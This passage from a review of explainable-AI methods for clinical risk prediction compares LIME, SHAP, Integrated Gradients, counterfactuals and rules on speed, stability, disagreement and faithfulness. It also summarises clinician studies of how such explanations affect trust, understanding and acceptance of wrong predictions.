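| LIME | Fan and colleagues | Neural networks | Diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time | Not given | 1.7 s |
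| KernelSHAP | Alalawi | Logistic regression | 12 | Colab notebook, processor not given | 0.12 s |
| KernelSHAP | Alalawi | Support vector machine | 12 | Colab notebook, processor not given | 2.05 s |
| KernelSHAP | Fan and colleagues | Neural networks | Diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time | Not given | 7.8 s |
| KernelSHAP | Fah and colleagues | Four non-tree models | 65 | Not given | 32 s |
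| Integrated Gradients | Fan and colleagues | Neural networks | Diagnosis codes and laboratory results over time | Not given | About 1.1 s |
| Counterfactual (Wachter) | Kostrzewa and Zięba | Small neural network | 8–30 | Apple M4 Pro laptop | 0.006 s |
| Four counterfactuals (DiCE) | Alalawi | Boosted trees | 12 | Colab notebook, processor not given | 0.22 s |
| Anchors | No comparable clinical figure | – | – | – | 0.18–8.51 s on income data |

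Explaining all 132.9 million eCARTv5 scores from the retrospective test for an audit would take about 15 days on one machine with TreeSHAP, at 0.01 seconds per score, and more than thirty years with KernelSHAP. The actual time could be longer, because eCARTv5 has more inputs than any model in the table whose number of inputs is stated.

### Stability when nothing relevant has changed

The simplest test of stability is to run a method twice on the same patient and model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did this for 120 people in US census data, with a random forest that predicts income. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across reruns than KernelSHAP, although it used 5,000 altered copies of the person's record each time. The data are not clinical, but the noise comes from random sampling, which LIME also uses on patient records. TreeSHAP, Integrated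 Gradients and transparent models draw no random sample, so a rerun gives the same numbers.

Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model, and used the rerun differences as a noise floor, the change that repetition alone produces. In one version, everyone aged 44 to 90 was assigned the age 67. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than the noise floor in all six versions. LIME's did so in only two, and in the other four a reader could not have distinguished the effect of the age bands from that of rerunning LIME.

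Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model and raise the same alert but show different attributions for age if one rounds ages before entering them.

Running LIME many times reveals its noise. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran it 20 times on each of two patients to get consistent explanations of a heart-attack risk model. At the speeds in the table, 20 runs would take between 1 and 34 seconds. Fixing the random seed is faster, but it hides the noise by making the software draw the same sample every time. The model wrongly labelled one of the two patients, who was at low risk, as high-risk. LIME gave the patient's age (over 75) and history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as the reasons, so a consistent explanation can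 look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong.

Counterfactuals can change even more between runs. Alalawi could not fix the random seed in DiCE and ran it twice for the same patient with predicted cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). One run reached a healthy prediction by raising albumin and bilirubin by more than two standard deviations each. The other run found four counterfactuals that left both values essentially unchanged. Two altered only less prominent inputs such as cholesterol and creatinine, one lowered the liver enzyme AST, and the last mainly lowered another liver enzyme, GGT. All these answers can be valid, since different changes may reverse the same prediction, but a doctor who saw only one run would get a misleading idea of what mattered. Raising bilirubin is also a strange way to reach a healthy prediction, because bilirubin usually rises as the liver fails.

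A second test changes the patient's data very slightly. Fah and colleagues made ten nearly identical copies of each person and calculated

robustness = largest value of (change in the attributions ÷ change in the inputs)

so a lower score is better. SHAP scored lower than LIME for all six models in all three comparisons. In the comparison of people with and without mild cognitive impairment, the averages were 39 for SHAP and 149 for LIME.

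These scores do not mean that SHAP is four times as stable as LIME, because the two methods can express attributions in different units. Patel rescaled the attributions for this reason before comparing their sizes. The input changes also had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so sampling noise may account for much of LIME's score. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, and it scored between 2.5 and 3.7 on random forests. On boosted trees, it scored 2.8 in one comparison but 76 and 96 in the others. A tree's output can jump when an input crosses a split, and an exact attribution must then jump too.

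For the example patient, increasing the respiratory rate from 24 to 25 raises the predicted risk from 20% to 50%. An explanation that stayed the same despite that change would be stable but wrong. Low sensitivity to input changes is therefore desirable only where the prediction barely moves.

### Stability when the model changes

Hospitals periodically retrain their models, and training the same kind of model twice on the same data can produce slightly different results. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested whether counterfactuals still hold after such changes. They ran each counterfactual, unchanged, through 200 altered versions of the network, some with new starting weights, others with added or deleted training cases or a different design.

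When the model changed, an average of 58.6% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid on the diabetes data and 67.8% on the breast cancer data. When only the starting weights changed, 50% remained valid on the breast cancer data, even though networks with new starting weights disagreed with the original on fewer than 5% of test cases across the four datasets. The method makes the smallest possible change to a patient's data, which leaves the altered patient just past the threshold, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the result again.

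More robust counterfactuals require larger changes. The RobX method kept nearly all its counterfactuals valid, but on the diabetes data they were three times as far from the patient. Robustness matters most when someone needs time to act on the advice, as with a weight-loss target. A counterfactual in an alert that a nurse reads immediately only has to be valid for the current model.

Attributions also vary between models. Alalawi ranked the 12 inputs by average SHAP value for each of five models and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three tree-based models agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96, but their correlations with the support vector machine were only 0.52 to 0.57. SHAP may have described all the models correctly, because different models can use different inputs to reach similar predictions.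 These differences are a reason to be cautious about drawing biological conclusions from any one model's ranking.

In a 2025 study cited by Alalawi, Rai and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on British lung cancer records and found that both became less consistent as the outcome became rarer. Most events that clinical risk models predict are rare, so methods that are stable on a balanced dataset may be less stable on a hospital ward.

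A counterfactual for one patient may also apply to others. Li and colleagues took the change that corrected one misread electrocardiogram and applied it to other recordings with the same error. The change corrected 43% to 58% of them, depending on the condition. Reusing counterfactuals this way is useful for finding recurring errors, but about half of the similar cases needed a different explanation.

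### The disagreement problem

Two methods can rank the inputs differently for the same prediction by the same model. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and Krishna and colleagues proposed several ways to measure it in 2022. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods have in common. If one method lists lactate, respiratory rate and age, and another lists lactate, age and pulse, their feature agreement is two thirds. Sign agreement counts a shared input only if both methods also agree on whether it raised or lowered the risk. Rank correlation compares the order of the whole list.

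Brankovic, Cook and colleagues published an early measurement of explanation methods on clinical data in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024). They used records from Australian hospitals to predict deterioration in adults on wards and readmission in children. They applied SHAP to boosted trees and a neural network, and also explained the network with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the prediction backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

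Their preprint, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), gives the detailed results:

| Inputs compared | Full agreement, deterioration | Full agreement, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 84% | 55% |
| Top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |
| Top three | Under 3% | – |

Some of this fall is inevitable, because it is harder for all the methods to match on three inputs than on one. Many vital signs also rise and fall together, so a list that names oxygen saturation and another that names oxygen flow may point a clinician to the same breathing problem. The figures also mix disagreement between methods with differences between models, since the boosted trees and the network may have relied on different inputs.

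Among correctly predicted deteriorations, an administrative input such as length of stay ranked first in 37% of the SHAP explanations for boosted trees but in 2.7% of the Deep Taylor explanations for the network. This gap also makes the 84% agreement on the top input hard to explain unless the figures come from different groups of patients.

Brankovic and colleagues also checked the explanations against hospital records of which vital sign had triggered each deterioration alert. They compared that vital sign with the top input in the explanation given up to eight hours earlier. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on boosted trees, 69% for SHAP on the network and 73% for Deep Taylor Decomposition. When they excluded cases with an administrative input at the top, all three rates rose to between 75% and 80%.

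This check measures whether an explanation predicts what will go wrong, which clinicians want to know, but not whether it is faithful to the model. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, SHAP's ranking it first was correct, even though length of stay can't trigger an alert. Brankovic and colleagues concluded that explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help find faults in a model. The first conclusion seems fair whether the model or the explanation was at fault, because either would have misled the clinician.

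Later studies have found that LIME and SHAP agree closely in some cases and hardly at all in others. In two of Fah and colleagues' comparisons, the methods shared seven to nine of their top ten inputs. In the third, which separated people with memory complaints from those without, they shared just one for the neural network. That network had an AUROC of only 0.57, so there was little real pattern to explain.

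Fah and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP agreed on the direction of influence for only about half the inputs, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence that the methods disagree than it looks, because they appear to have compared directions after averaging across all patients. SHAP values measured relative to a group's average largely cancel out when averaged over that same group, and the sign of the small remainder means little. A fair test would compare the directions for each patient separately.

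Alalawi found that LIME and SHAP shared one to four of their top five inputs. The overlap was highest for random forests and lowest for logistic regression, whereas Fah and colleagues found the closest agreement on linear models. But their comparisons differ. Alalawi compared LIME's explanation of one typical patient with SHAP's average over many patients, so some of the mismatch may only reflect how that patient differs from the average. In *Can we explain machine learning-based prediction for rupture status assessments*, a study of brain aneurysms, LIME and SHAP produced essentially the same explanations for a boosted-tree model's predictions.

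Explanations can differ and all be correct if the methods measure different things, although Brankovic and colleagues argue that when explanations vary, at least some must be incorrect. SHAP gives the example patient's lactate 20 points from one baseline and 0 from another, and both values are exact. Disagreement is evidence of error only when the methods use the same model, baseline and output scale, and when they differ by more than reruns of the same method do. Few of the clinical comparisons meet all these conditions. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear formula to altered copies of a patient's data and can share faults.

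### Faithfulness

Removal tests measure faithfulness by deleting inputs and watching the prediction. Fan and colleagues used two. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls after removing the inputs that an explanation marks as important, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls after removing the inputs marked as unimportant, so a small fall is good. They combined the two as

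score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose an explanation marks respiratory rate and lactate as important for the example patient, and the test removes an input by setting it to a normal value. Removing those two lowers the risk from 50% to 10%, and removing age lowers it from 50% to 45%, so the score is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. An explanation that marked age and lactate as important would score 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, so the test correctly ranks the first explanation higher.

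The table shows how often each method had the better score across nine pairs, each combining one network with one prediction task. Gradient-weighted attention could run on only six of the pairs. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity at a baseline, and GIM adjusts the gradients to suit attention layers.

| Method | Beat random choice | Beat LIME | Beat KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
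| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |

In three of the nine pairs, LIME did worse than picking inputs at random. This may be partly because it used only 200 altered copies per patient, whereas Fah and colleagues and Alalawi used 5,000. If the time grew in proportion, 5,000 copies would take about 42 seconds per patient. The number of wins also doesn't show how large the margins were. One of the nine models, the Transformer, performed poorly, predicting length of stay with 24% accuracy, against 58% to 59% for the other two networks.

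Bilodeau and colleagues tested what happens when an input changes a little, whereas a removal test takes inputs away altogether. Their finding that LIME sometimes did much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the removal results. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so calling a method "the most faithful" is meaningful only if the question being tested is specified.

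Removal tests of this kind also ignore the size of the attributions. For the example patient, SHAP gives values of 20, 20 and 5, and narrow LIME gives 30, 30 and 5. Both rank the inputs in the same order, so both score 0.38. The test can't show which set of numbers is right, or that respiratory rate and lactate matter mainly in combination.

A more serious problem is that removing features creates unrealistic patient records, as interventional SHAP also does. If the test makes creatinine normal but leaves urea very high, the predicted risk may fall because creatinine mattered or because the network behaves erratically on unrealistic data. Either way, the fall counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. Setting a deleted lactate reading to zero would be worse, because no living patient has a lactate of zero.

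The choice of replacement values can also favour some methods. Integrated Gradients has an advantage if the test replaces deleted values with the method's own baseline. Using values from similar real patients would make the altered records more plausible, but correlated inputs could still carry much of the deleted information. Retraining the model without the deleted inputs avoids implausible records, but it tests a different model from the one in use.

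Patel points out that LIME and KernelSHAP also run the model on unrealistic patient records when they compute an explanation. The usual internal checks don't detect this. A good linear fit shows only that LIME matches the model on altered copies of a patient's record, most of which may not describe any real person. In Patel's experiment, the quality of that fit stayed almost constant even where the attributions changed.

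## How clinicians rate different explanations

When clinicians compare several explanations of the same prediction, they usually prefer attributions to counterfactuals and rules, and they most often favour SHAP charts. However, the studies are small, and the explanations differed in layout and length as well as method.

### Three explanation types for one model

Brown and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used Integrated Gradients (attributions), CoMTE (counterfactuals) and Anchors (rules) to explain the predictions of their neural network, which does the same job as eCARTv5. Of the 62 people who started the online survey, 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not state a role. They worked at two US academic medical centres and took 48 minutes on average.

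All five patients in the survey were at high risk. The researchers took real records from the top 5% for predicted risk and changed some of the values to raise the risk further. Each case had three steps:

1. The participant learned that the model had rated the patient as high-risk, and saw a table with 13 of the model's 55 inputs.
2. The participant listed the five inputs that seemed most important.
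3. The participant saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they could revise the list. They also rated how far they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the model, that it had helped them understand the model, and that they understood the explanation itself.

The table gives the averages. Ratings run from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and 0 is neutral.

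| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five inputs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions raised stated trust by 0.17 points more than counterfactuals and 0.21 points more than rules, after adjustment for explanation order, the case and participants' characteristics. Both differences are statistically significant but small. A gap of 0.17 is equivalent to one answer in six moving up one step, such as from "neutral" to "agree somewhat". Even attributions averaged only about halfway between those two answers.

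At the end of the survey, participants rated each type of explanation in general. Attributions again had the highest average for trust, at 0.74 against 0.46 for counterfactuals and 0.41 for rules, but the differences were no longer significant (P = 0.059). Differences in understanding were not significant either, and rules scored nearly as high as attributions (0.82 against 0.85). Attributions still differed clearly from the other types only in how much they had influenced participants' views of what mattered. The loss of significance is weak evidence that the preference had gone away, because the closing questionnaire collected one answer per person for each type instead of five and so was less able to detect a small difference.

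The written comments were more lopsided. Fifteen of the 24 comments on attributions were positive, while 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals and 12 of the 25 on rules were negative.

Attributions changed the revised lists most, and these lists are the study's only measure of something participants did. But the attribution displays also named more inputs, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.8 for the counterfactuals and rules. They showed the five inputs with the largest attributions, plus any others that appeared in the same patient's counterfactual or rule. Some of the extra changes may have occurred because participants had more inputs to choose from when making a list of five.

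Brown and colleagues had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so their ratings can be used to compare the three types but not to measure how much trust an explanation adds. Participants who agreed that an explanation had increased their trust were guessing how they would have felt without it. Participants also had little reason to doubt any prediction, because a physician on the research team had checked that all five patients would look high-risk. The study therefore can't show whether any type of explanation helps clinicians notice a wrong prediction.

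Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Counterfactuals appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations, as often as attributions did, even though they received the most negative comments. Some clinicians may want a counterfactual as a supplement but not as the main explanation. Most participants also wanted less detail. Thirty of 39 preferred only the largest attributions, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to the full rule.

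### Reasons for preferring SHAP

Interviews give a better idea of why clinicians like attributions. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany. The researchers showed them a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw one patient's prediction explained with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and a two-condition rule from Anchors.

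Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which gave them a quick overview, and ten said the chart agreed with their clinical judgement. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the chart showed that it did. Several clinicians did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it. Some also wanted the chart to show normal ranges and recent trends, since a steep rise can matter more than a single reading.

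Ten participants ranked the rule last, mostly because two conditions seemed too few. "I already knew that," said the internist. The rule lost credit for confirming what clinicians expected, although the SHAP chart had gained credit for doing so. The difference may be that the chart also showed the other five measurements, so clinicians still had something to learn from it. The rule also applied to any risk from 67% to 100%, and one cardiologist pointed out that such a wide band doesn't help to decide which patient to see first. Two participants nevertheless ranked the rule first, and others thought it would suit a discharge letter or a doctor from another specialty.

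Opinions on counterfactuals were more divided. Six participants misread the three alternatives as the same patient on successive occasions. That mistake could be dangerous, because each alternative has a lower risk than the real patient, so the table would seem to show someone recovering. Seven complained about how long it took to read so many digits. Several raised the causal objection without prompting. A cardiologist worried that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

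Even so, 12 participants commented positively on how counterfactuals helped them decide when to trust the model, compared with 11 for SHAP and seven for Anchors. Clinicians may like one explanation best but find another more useful for checking a prediction. Eight participants wanted a combination, and Haas and colleagues recommend showing SHAP by default and letting the clinician open the counterfactuals when a prediction looks doubtful.

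Few researchers have asked clinicians about LIME. In a pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians to rate the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5. A global SHAP plot averaged 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. The participants also saw SHAP charts for individual patients, but the paper gives no rating for them. The plot that scored 4.5 ranked the inputs across the whole dataset, so the pilot doesn't show that clinicians prefer SHAP to LIME for explaining one patient's risk.

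One complaint was that LIME was too technical for routine use. This may have had more to do with how the researchers presented LIME than with how it works, since software can draw its output as the same kind of bar chart as SHAP's. One physician liked being able to use counterfactuals to "tell the patient what to change", but that advice assumes that changing the input would change the patient's real risk and not just the model's estimate.

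### A transparent model in last place

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, included a transparent model in their comparison. They asked ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission. Five of the doctors specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real patients and saw three explanations for each one:

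- a SHAP chart for a boosted-tree model
- a small decision tree from AraucanaXAI, a post hoc method that works rather like LIME but fits a tree instead of a linear formula to cases similar to the patient
- a Bayesian network, which is transparent and made its own prediction.

The doctors rated how easily they understood each explanation and how much it helped them decide. SHAP was rated highest on both questions and the Bayesian network lowest, although the network was the only one of the three that served as its own explanation. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video may not have prepared the doctors well enough to read the network.

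This result is only weak evidence against transparent models in general, because a Bayesian network is much harder to understand than a points score such as NEWS2. None of these comparisons included a points score, a rule list or an explainable boosting machine, so they don't show how clinicians rate the transparent models hospitals are most likely to use compared with SHAP.

### How long the explanations take to read

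Bergomi and colleagues timed two of the ten doctors, one from each specialty. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, between 20 and 30 seconds on the Bayesian network and more than 30 seconds on the tree.

These doctors took more than a thousand times as long to read the SHAP chart as TreeSHAP takes to calculate it, and about twice as long as KernelSHAP took for Fan and colleagues' neural networks. For one patient, a shorter display would usually save more time than a faster algorithm.

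A triage nurse has two to five minutes per patient, so 17 seconds would take up 6% to 14% of that time, and 30 seconds would take up 10% to 25%. These doctors took more than a minute per patient to read all three explanations. The clinicians who asked for several types together might feel differently during a busy shift.

The times are rough. The two doctors were thinking aloud as they read, which probably slowed them down, and they had only just learned how the explanations worked. Bergomi and colleagues also found it hard to tell exactly when a doctor had moved from one explanation to the next. Someone who saw the same SHAP chart every day would presumably need less than 17 seconds, but the ranking of the three explanations may be more reliable than the times.

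### Nurses, physicians and specialties

In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians rated explanations as more important than nurses did, and the gap widened during the survey. Before seeing the cases, nurses rated the importance of explanations at 1.0 on average, on a scale from −2 to +2, and physicians rated it at 1.5. Afterwards, the nurses' average was still 1.0, but the physicians' had risen to 1.89.

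Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to reason about diagnosis and treatment, whereas nurses more often follow a set protocol. This fits NEWS2, where a nurse's next step depends on the total score and not on which observations produced it. An explanation would not change that step, though it might help the doctor who arrives at the bedside. Brown and colleagues also cite earlier research by Barda and colleagues, in which physicians wanted to know more about the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

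Nurses and physicians differed in how much they valued explanations in general. Profession had no significant effect on how much an explanation increased trust or understanding, or on how many inputs a participant re-ranked. With 21 nurses and 17 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Specialty seemed to matter more in Pavia. The infectious disease doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their cases, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled emergency physicians' mental flowcharts. Experience may matter as well, since doctors with at least ten years in their specialty were almost evenly split, with 48% for SHAP and 44% for the tree.

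However, each specialty had five doctors, so each doctor made a fifth of the group's choices. A single emergency doctor who always chose the tree would account for 20 of the 36 percentage points. Ratings differed significantly between specialties for the Bayesian network, but not for SHAP or the tree.

Doctors' preferences also seem to vary a great deal. Two doctors independently rated each patient's explanations, and Bergomi and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. No pair reached 0.4 for any method. Each pair combined an infectious disease doctor with an emergency doctor, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from specialty rather than individual taste.

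### Charts, tables and text

In most of these studies, the format of the explanation changed along with the method:

| Study | Clinicians | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule or tree | Highest rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 39 | Graphs over time with bars | Graphs over time with dotted lines | Text | Attribution |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 | Bar chart | Table of numbers | Text | SHAP |
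| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 | Chart | – | Tree | SHAP |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | Global SHAP plot; local LIME explanation | Sentence | – | Global SHAP plot |

Presentation may have affected the rankings in Haas and colleagues' interviews. A cardiologist could have ranked SHAP first because they liked bar charts, whatever the bars measured. Six participants misread the table of counterfactuals as a time series, which clear labels or one sentence per counterfactual might have prevented without changing the method.

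Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the two. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 UK medical students explanations of predictions from QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that changes one input at a time to its baseline value and reports how far the prediction falls. With a patient who has none of the three features as the baseline, Occlusion-1 would give the example patient's respiratory rate and lactate 30 points each, instead of SHAP's 20.

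Occlusion-1 values are easy to put into words, but they don't add up to the prediction. One of the invented patients, a 65-year-old smoker, had a 31.9% risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer. Her explanation attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to heavy smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracted 2.2 for her body mass index. The total is about 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk. Each number correctly shows how the prediction would change if only that factor were different, but a reader who treated the numbers as shares of the risk would be badly confused.

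All participants saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as text, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". Participants rated their understanding of each explanation and their trust in it from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the Occlusion-1 ratings were than the SHAP ratings, after adjusting for differences between participants and cases. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

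| Rating | Occlusion-1 format | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Chart | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Understanding | Text | 0.80* | 0.67* |
| Trust | Chart | 0.39 | 0.57* |
| Trust | Text | 0.46* | 0.23 |

The simpler method, Occlusion-1, had a clear advantage over SHAP in understanding only when it was presented as text. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. The trust results fit this conclusion less well, because the medical students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, although both had the same format. The experiment also had no text version of SHAP, because the researchers could not find a short and accurate way to put a Shapley value into words, so the text's advantage may have come partly from the simpler method.

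Written explanations may help most when they accompany a chart. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested charts that explain AI predictions, with and without text written by a language model. The 128 participants rated their trust at 4.01 out of 5 with the text and 3.76 without it, and their understanding at 3.96 with it and 3.61 without. The increase in trust is about as large as the gaps between explanation types in Brown and colleagues' study, although the participants were not necessarily clinicians and the questions were different. If adding text can affect trust as much as changing the method does, we can't learn much about the method from a study that varies both at once.

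### Reading the bars and knowing what they measure

*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for SHAP. The researchers added SHAP values to the screen of an authorised sepsis test and showed eight assessments based on real patients to each of 30 clinicians, half of them nurses. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP.

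The only alternative was a screen with no SHAP values, so the unanimous preference can't show that SHAP is better than a counterfactual or a plain list of abnormal results. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people rarely object to extra information they can ignore. The company that makes the test would benefit from such a result, and the study's abstract does not state whether any of the researchers work there.

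In Rago and colleagues' study, 86% of the medical students correctly named the most important input in at least three of their four cases. They did much worse when asked to pick the correct definition of the explanation's percentages from four options. For SHAP, a typical student chose correctly about 24% of the time, no better than guessing. For Occlusion-1, it was about 39%, which is better than chance but still low. The difference between the methods was not significant.

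People can evidently find the longest bar without knowing what its length means. Watson and colleagues' 98% could be consistent with this, depending on how much understanding their questions required. Knowing which bar is longest is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which observation to repeat first, but not for working out what the score would be if lactate were normal. A doctor who sees a SHAP value of 20 points for the example patient's lactate might expect a normal lactate to lower the risk from 50% to 30%, when the model would give 20%.

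### When two explanations conflict

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same patient. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce, Brankovic and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care whether such disagreement would bother them. They used a model that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's early-warning score will trigger an alert. For each of two patients, they presented two explanations, each listing three factors. For one patient, the first explanation's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alert, and the second explanation omitted that sign. For the other patient, both explanations included the vital sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently.

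The clinicians were not very concerned, provided the alert was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and would then examine the patient to find out what was wrong. This is sensible for an early-warning alert, because the next step is to see the patient whatever the explanation. It would be less sensible for a choice between treatments. One senior doctor made the same distinction, and would trust the system to list the patients to see first but not to choose a drug or dose.

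However, the researchers deliberately chose cases in which the alert was correct. A nurse on a ward doesn't know that when an alert arrives, and many alerts are false alarms. An explanation that makes no clinical sense could be a hint that the alert is false, and clinicians who learn to disregard odd explanations lose that hint. The interviews can't show how the clinicians would have reacted to a strange explanation of a wrong alert.

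Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they trusted a system more when it matched their own reasoning, and three said ambiguous factors could confuse them. They preferred trends in vital signs to length of stay as a reason, because it is well known that patients who stay longer are at greater risk. Some thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new, and that clinicians later rely more on their experience of whether its alerts are right.

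### What stated trust leaves out

Researchers mean different things by trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions from different studies, including "What is your trust level in this AI model", "Did you trust the AI assistance to correctly grade the injuries?" and whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions". A doctor could agree with the last and still trust the model very little. Brown and colleagues asked about an increase in trust, while Rago and colleagues asked about trust in the explanation rather than the model, so their numbers are not comparable.

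Most of the samples are also too small to support firm conclusions. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support and found that the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. In these studies, explanations generally increased trust and confidence but often increased mental effort. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease, only 11% of which used feedback from health professionals to evaluate their explanations. The clinicians who do take part may be unusually interested in AI. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, and more than a third of the people who started Brown and colleagues' survey did not finish it.

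Clinicians judge an explanation partly by whether it matches what they already believe, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Suppose a model relies heavily on length of stay. A faithful explanation would show this and look unhelpful to the intensive care clinicians in Australia. An unfaithful one that highlighted respiratory rate instead would look better and probably earn a higher rating. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier interview study of 11 clinicians in which SHAP was again the favourite. The study warned that SHAP could create a false sense of understanding and reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks.

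Trust can also rise higher than it should. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) did compare predictions with and without explanations, though for a different task, marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Specialists' average trust score was 8.8 for the software with explanations, 7.3 for the black box and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The researchers took the specialists' slightly greater trust in the explained software than in themselves, together with their comments, as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

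In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians rated their trust in an interpretable system at 5.2 out of 7. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses when they used it, but not significantly more accurate. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it affected their behaviour.

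Clinicians might rate explanations highly and still accept wrong predictions. The study of doctors in Pavia by Bergomi and colleagues came closest to showing this. Each doctor saw ten patients, chosen so that the model was right about five and wrong about five. The doctors knew that some predictions were wrong but not which ones. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The two doctors who had said they were sceptical of AI agreed with 90%, while the three who were familiar with it agreed with 70% to 80%.

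Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the interviews suggest that many of these patients were borderline cases. Every doctor also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have encouraged them to accept the rest. Because the researchers asked for agreement only once per patient, after all three explanations, they can't tell whether SHAP, the tree or the Bayesian network persuaded the doctors most, or whether the prediction alone would have been enough. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record each clinician's decision before and after every explanation.

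## Whether explanations change what clinicians decide

Clinicians often change their decisions when they see a model's prediction. In recent experiments, adding an explanation changed their average accuracy little, and explanations have seldom helped them notice a wrong prediction. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare decisions made without the model, with the prediction alone, and with both the prediction and an explanation. The Pavia study, in which doctors agreed with 86% of predictions although only half were correct, had no group that saw predictions alone.

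### How researchers measure reliance

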